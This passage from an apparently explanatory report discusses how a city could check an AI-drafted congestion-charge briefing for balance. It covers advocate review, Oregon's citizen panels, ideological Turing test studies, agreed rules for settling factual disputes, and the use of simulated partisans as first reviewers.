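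Disclosure could also affect who comes to the event. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as summarising content and moderating discussion to 1,850 Germans, who were randomly assigned to be told that either AI or people would do them. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. This negative effect was larger among those who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial to society. If many people who see AI as risky declined the city's invitation, the sample would become less representative before anyone read the briefing.

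If opponents of the charge trust AI less than supporters do, a note saying that a language model drafted the briefing could lower their approval more, even if the text treats both sides well. The staff can check this by showing the note to a random half of the test readers at the start and not telling the other half until after they have rated the briefing. If the approval gap appears only among readers who saw the note, rewriting the opponents' column is unlikely to close it.

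## Review by advocates of each side

In an advocate review, committed supporters and opponents of a policy read the draft briefing before anyone uses it, point out what is wrong and suggest better wording. Their comments show the staff which sentences to change, while low ratings from opponents of the congestion charge would show only that opponents dislike the briefing.

Someone who has campaigned against road charges has made the case at many public meetings and learned which arguments persuade people. They would notice if the best argument was missing, whereas an ordinary reader can judge only the arguments on the page. They would also notice a good argument put badly. For example, the draft's line about people who work at night is true but vague, and a campaigner who had talked to nurses could add the detail about the last bus to the hospital. Advocates also have a reason to look hard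 for faults in the other side's column. The same motive tempts them to exaggerate, so they are probably better at finding faults than at judging how serious those faults are.

### How one survey programme uses advocates

In surveys by the Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing alone and then rate the arguments. Before a survey begins, the program has supporters and opponents of each proposal review the material. According to its *Policy Positions Supported by Both Democrats & Republicans* (2024), the reviewers check that the briefing is accurate and balanced, and that the arguments are the strongest ones each side is making. For surveys on federal policy, the program consults senior congressional staff from both parties and outside experts from across the political spectrum.

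Asking for the strongest arguments people are already making works well for a bill that Congress has debated for years. It works less well for a new local proposal, because the best objection may come from a resident who has not yet spoken in public.

The Program for Public Consultation gives differing descriptions of how much power its reviewers have. *What is Public Consultation?* says that policymakers and advocates on different sides may "propose and finally approve" the information and arguments, which would let either side block a survey. *About Us* mentions only "input from experts on all sides", which would leave the decision to the staff. Neither explains what happens when one side rejects a sentence that the other insists on. The programme publishes the content of its surveys, so outsiders can judge the arguments for themselves, but they cannot tell from a finished questionnaire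 which objections the staff turned down.

Review by both sides does not make the two cases equally convincing. Voice of the People's *Government and Elections* describes a survey in which fewer than half of every group found an argument against a two-part constitutional amendment convincing. Ultimately, 75% of respondents favoured the amendment, including 66% of Republicans. The case against it may have been weak, or the reviewers may not have been the best people to defend that case.

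The Program for Public Consultation also argues that support for a policy is unlikely to fade when voters hear counterarguments, because its respondents have already heard the strongest ones. This is plausible if the reviewers did supply the strongest ones. The programme could test this by showing the same respondents an opposing campaign's best advertisement some weeks later and asking again whether they support the policy.

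Finding the reviewers is a lot of work, as it would have been for Pennsylvania's 60 proposals. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) describes a series of surveys with more than 100 policy questions on 15 topics. One person could review several related questions, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

### Citizen panels and ballot pamphlets

Several American states let voters decide on proposed laws directly, and two of them use advocates in different ways without letting either side control the whole text. In California, each side writes an argument about a state ballot measure and a rebuttal of the other side's argument. The state prints all four texts in the guide it sends to voters. No official agency checks them for accuracy, although a voter can ask a court to remove a false or misleading statement before the guide goes to print.

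This arrangement guarantees that real advocates make each side's case, as Mill wanted. In a rebuttal, an advocate can also expose a misleading claim more quickly than an official could. But if the rebuttal must be short, the advocate will answer the most damaging claim and may let smaller errors stand. Neither side has a reason to mention a consequence that embarrasses both.

Oregon supplements the campaigns' arguments with text that the campaigns do not control. The state's pamphlet may include arguments about each measure, an explanatory statement, an estimate of the financial impact and a statement from the Citizens' Initiative Review (Oregon Secretary of State, 2026). Under Oregon law, two supporters and two opponents draft the explanatory statement with a fifth person, whom the four choose. If they can't agree, the Secretary of State chooses the fifth person.

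In the Citizens' Initiative Review, ordinary voters write the statement on a ballot measure. Communication Currents describes a panel of 24 people, randomly selected to match the electorate in age, ethnicity, education, place of residence and party. They spend five days hearing from both campaigns and from policy experts, and discussing the measure with the help of facilitators. The statement they write together gives key facts and arguments for and against, and the state sends it to every household with a registered voter. After a first trial in 2010, Oregon set up a permanent commission to run the reviews. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (2016) reports that two panels met in 2012, one on a tax measure and the other on private casinos, and that each produced a single page.

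Campaigners therefore have to persuade 24 people who can question them and hear the reply. A claim that campaigners cannot defend under questioning is unlikely to appear on the page. The panel can also reject purely tactical objections more easily than an organiser who needs both campaigns' approval can.

Researchers who evaluated the reviews concluded that they can make voters' beliefs about a measure more accurate. This shows that readers can learn the facts a panel selects, but it is weaker evidence that the panel treated both sides fairly, because readers could learn accurate facts that mostly helped one campaign. The Democracy Fund, which has funded the organisation behind the reviews, reports that both panels' judgements in 2012 matched the election results. Both would match by chance a quarter of the time, and some voters had read the panels' statements before voting. A panel could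 also agree with the majority while describing the minority's case badly.

Trust in the panel also depends on what people know about it. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that when Massachusetts tried the method in 2016, people in focus groups wanted more detail about how it worked before trusting its findings. It adds that Oregon's reviews relied on private money, which could raise the same doubts about influence as the unnamed foundation behind the Pennsylvania poll.

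A panel of 24 that meets for five days takes 120 person-days to review one measure. Reviewing the 60 proposals in the Pennsylvania briefing this way would take 7,200 person-days. The city has only one proposal and a two-page briefing, so it could ask six residents with no strong view to spend an evening questioning a supporter and an opponent, then choose between the wordings those two suggest.

### Whether a side recognises its own case

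An organiser can also test whether a model has captured how a side argues. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his challenge, in which Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, would do the same among libertarians. Similarly, a model's case against the congestion charge passes if opponents of the charge cannot tell it from one that an opponent wrote.

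In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons that someone on their own side of an issue might give and three that someone on the other side might. The issues were Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written it.

The researchers used two pass marks. An imitation met the absolute mark if people on the side being imitated answered "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative mark if they rated it at least as highly as their average rating of their own side's genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

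| Who wrote the imitation | Side they imitated | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of the vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of the vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

Non-vegans were lukewarm even about other non-vegans' reasons, rating them 4.49 on average, so few imitations by vegans could have earned an "agree". The vegans' poor result by the absolute mark therefore does not show that they are bad at imitating non-vegans. The city would need the same kind of baseline. If opponents of the charge agreed with only half of the model's arguments, the staff could not interpret that result without knowing how many arguments by other opponents the same people agreed with.

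Many genuine reasons also fall below the average for genuine reasons, so the relative pass rates do not mean that between 29% and 46% of the imitations were caricatures. The researchers also made the test easier to pass by removing insults and rewriting reasons in the first person. One writer had called people who refuse vaccines "idiots", which would have given the imitation away.

People who said they often discussed the issue with people who disagreed with them were no more likely to pass, and on veganism they were less likely to meet the absolute mark. The city should therefore not assume that an experienced campaigner for the charge can also write the case against it.

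*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* used longer texts. In this 2019 experiment, 902 Americans each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half were pretending. Another 746 people tried to pick out the fakes, with a bonus for correct answers. They did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party.

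The researchers measured this with d′, a statistic that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general habit of answering "real":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine statements that readers call real, and F is the share of fakes that they call real. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. If opponents in the city called 70% of genuine arguments and 50% of the model's arguments real, d′ would be 0.52 − 0, or 0.52. If both figures were 70%, d′ would be zero and the model would pass. With 50 opponents judging four arguments of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares would be about 9 percentage points, even if their judgements were independent, so a small test can detect a crude imitation but not one that is only slightly unconvincing.

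The fakes differed from the genuine statements in ways that human readers missed. A statistical program identified about 70% of them correctly, while people identified 50%. The readers could not ask questions, as Caplan's judges would have, and questioning might have exposed a writer who knew only the slogans.

Other experiments have found poorer imitations. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law, and found that they misrepresented their opponents. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* recounts a 1972 study in which supporters of military force (hawks) and their opponents (doves) wrote statements imitating each other. Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 imitations as too extreme, but also rejected 11 of 40 statements by other hawks. Doves rejected nine of 40 imitations and eight of 40 genuine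 statements. The results evidently vary with the issue and the task, so successful imitation on Brexit is little reason to expect the same on road charges.

Passing the test shows that a case sounds typical of its side, which is a lower standard than making it as strong as possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Brand and colleagues quote, wanted people to restate an opponent's view so well that the opponent would wish they had put it that way. These experiments also suggest that belonging to a side is a poor qualification for a reviewer. The city needs reviewers who know the arguments about road charges in detail and can explain what is missing, instead of only voting on whether the text sounds right.

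### Settling factual disputes in advance

Advocates who know the subject will disagree about facts. One way to handle such disagreements is adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted for scientific disputes. It requires the two sides to agree on what evidence would settle a question before they see that evidence. Scientists usually do this by designing a new experiment together. The city's staff don't have time for that, but they can ask the advocates to agree on how to use existing data.

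Suppose supporters want to delete the sentence "Shops and restaurants in the centre could lose customers who come by car". The two sides agree on five cities with similar charges. They also agree to use card spending in the centre, compared with cities that have no charge, instead of surveys of shopkeepers. Then they agree on what the briefing will print in each case:

| Result in the five cities | Wording |
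|---|---|
| Spending fell by more than 3% in at least four | Shops and restaurants in the centre would probably lose customers. |
| Spending fell by more than 3% in one, two or three | Shops and restaurants in the centre could lose customers. |
| Spending fell by more than 3% in none | The sentence comes out, and opponents may replace it. |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but both sides have a reason to choose fair ones if they do not know which side the data will support. An advocate who has already seen the figures could choose thresholds that favour their own side, so the staff should first ask each advocate what they know about the data. The participants still decide whether cleaner air is worth a 3% fall in trade.

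### A review round for the congestion briefing

The city could review its two pages in about a week. It would recruit two supporters and two opponents, choosing people on each side who hold their view for different reasons. A shop owner and a nurse who works nights, for example, would notice different omissions in the case against the charge.

Each side lists its strongest arguments in order of importance before seeing the draft. An advocate who reads the draft first may focus on correcting the arguments it contains and forget one it omits. The list also gives staff something definite to compare with the draft, and makes it harder for an advocate to present a new argument as essential later as a bargaining tactic.

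The advocates then mark omissions and distortions in both columns. For each objection, they give a reason, any evidence, and replacement wording of the same length as the original. To add an argument, a side has to shorten or remove something else in its own column, so that additions don't make the briefing too long to read. The other side can reply to each proposal before a neutral editor decides.

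One sentence in the supporters' column is "The income could pay for better public transport." Opponents object that this makes all the income sound available, when the cameras and billing would use about 30% of it, and that the city has not promised to improve anything. Supporters reply that the draft bylaw reserves whatever is left for public transport, so changing "could" to "might" would make the claim too weak. (The figure and the bylaw are invented.) Each version in the table has eight words.

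| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI draft | The income could pay for better public transport. |
| Opponents' proposal | Money left after costs might fund public transport. |
| Supporters' reply | Income after costs would pay for better buses. |
| Editor's decision | Income after costs would go to public transport. |

The editor accepts "after costs" because of the budget figures and "would" because of the bylaw, but removes "better" because the bylaw doesn't stop the city from cutting its existing bus budget by the same amount. Opponents may make that point in their own column if they cut about eight words elsewhere. The new sentence isn't what either side wanted, but it is more accurate than the draft and, on one point, more favourable to the charge.

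The city publishes the objections, the decisions and the editor's reasons with the briefing. All four advocates should then see the final wording, with every change marked, because in Pennsylvania the text changed after the committee had reviewed it.

### When advocates obstruct or do not represent their side

Some advocates will object for tactical reasons. An opponent might file 40 objections to delay the poll, or demand a "may" in every sentence that favours the charge. The city could limit each side to its ten most important objections about wording, set no limit on reports of factual errors, and apply any rule about cautious verbs to both columns. Publishing rejected objections under the advocates' names also discourages frivolous ones. A campaigner could still hold back a strong argument to surprise the other side at the event. The staff cannot prevent this, but they may find the same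 argument in residents' letters.

An organised group may know only its own members' reasons. Night-shift workers or people just outside the zone may have no group to speak for them. Staff may have to go to a residents' meeting or a bus depot to find reviewers, and pay them for their time.

Sorting arguments into two columns can obscure differences among people on the same side. Some residents might oppose this charge because they want a higher one, and others because they would prefer fewer parking spaces. Both groups belong in the column against the proposal, but they disagree with the shop owners about almost everything. The staff can let each group submit its strongest argument and label whose view it is, so that the column doesn't read as one person contradicting themselves. If an alternative has many supporters, it may deserve its own proposal.

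If the two sides cannot agree on a sentence, the editor decides. Neither side should have a veto, because the side that expects to lose the poll could use it to stop the event. This makes the editor's neutrality very important, so the city could follow Oregon and let the four advocates choose the editor. If they cannot agree on one, someone outside the city government could appoint the editor. Where there is too little evidence for a decision, the briefing can give both sides' estimates and their sources. If one side refuses to take part, the city can recruit other reviewers with the same view, but it should tell participants about the refusal and not claim that both sides approved the text.

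### Simulated partisans as first reviewers

Real advocates have limited patience, so staff may want to remove obvious faults before sending them a draft. A language model can play a shop owner, a nurse or a cycling campaigner and list objections within a minute. Staff can ask for 50 objections, check them against their folder and discard most.

The model's answers depend on the role the staff give it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured models' political positions by having them answer as voters, legislators or judges, and treats the results as specific to those roles. A model asked to play "an angry driver" will probably raise different objections from one asked to play "an economist who opposes the charge", and both sets may differ from the objections of opponents who live in the city. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) cites a study of 36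 countries in which models could tell opposing cultural values apart but did not consistently match the country or language of the person they were playing.

Simulated reviewers are probably weakest on personal experience and local knowledge. The AI-written comments in *DOCKET* rarely drew on experience, and the simulated South Korean citizens did not match the real ones. For example, a simulated nurse might ask whether the city had consulted hospitals but not know when the last bus leaves.

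A model playing an opponent may also approve a briefing too easily. When tested in May 2024 on 48 of the statements from the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, GPT-4 accepted fakes as genuine even more readily than people did. Later models may accept fewer fakes, but the staff should still give no weight to a simulated opponent's approval. They should treat its objections as questions to investigate.

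To find out what simulated reviewers miss, the staff can plant faults in an old briefing. They might reverse one fact, weaken three verbs, and delete one well-known argument and one that only local people would know. Real and simulated advocates would then review the same text, and the staff would count the faults each group found and the false alarms each raised. If the simulated reviewers caught the reversed fact but missed the local argument, the staff could use them for an early accuracy check and have the real advocates concentrate on finding what the draft left out.
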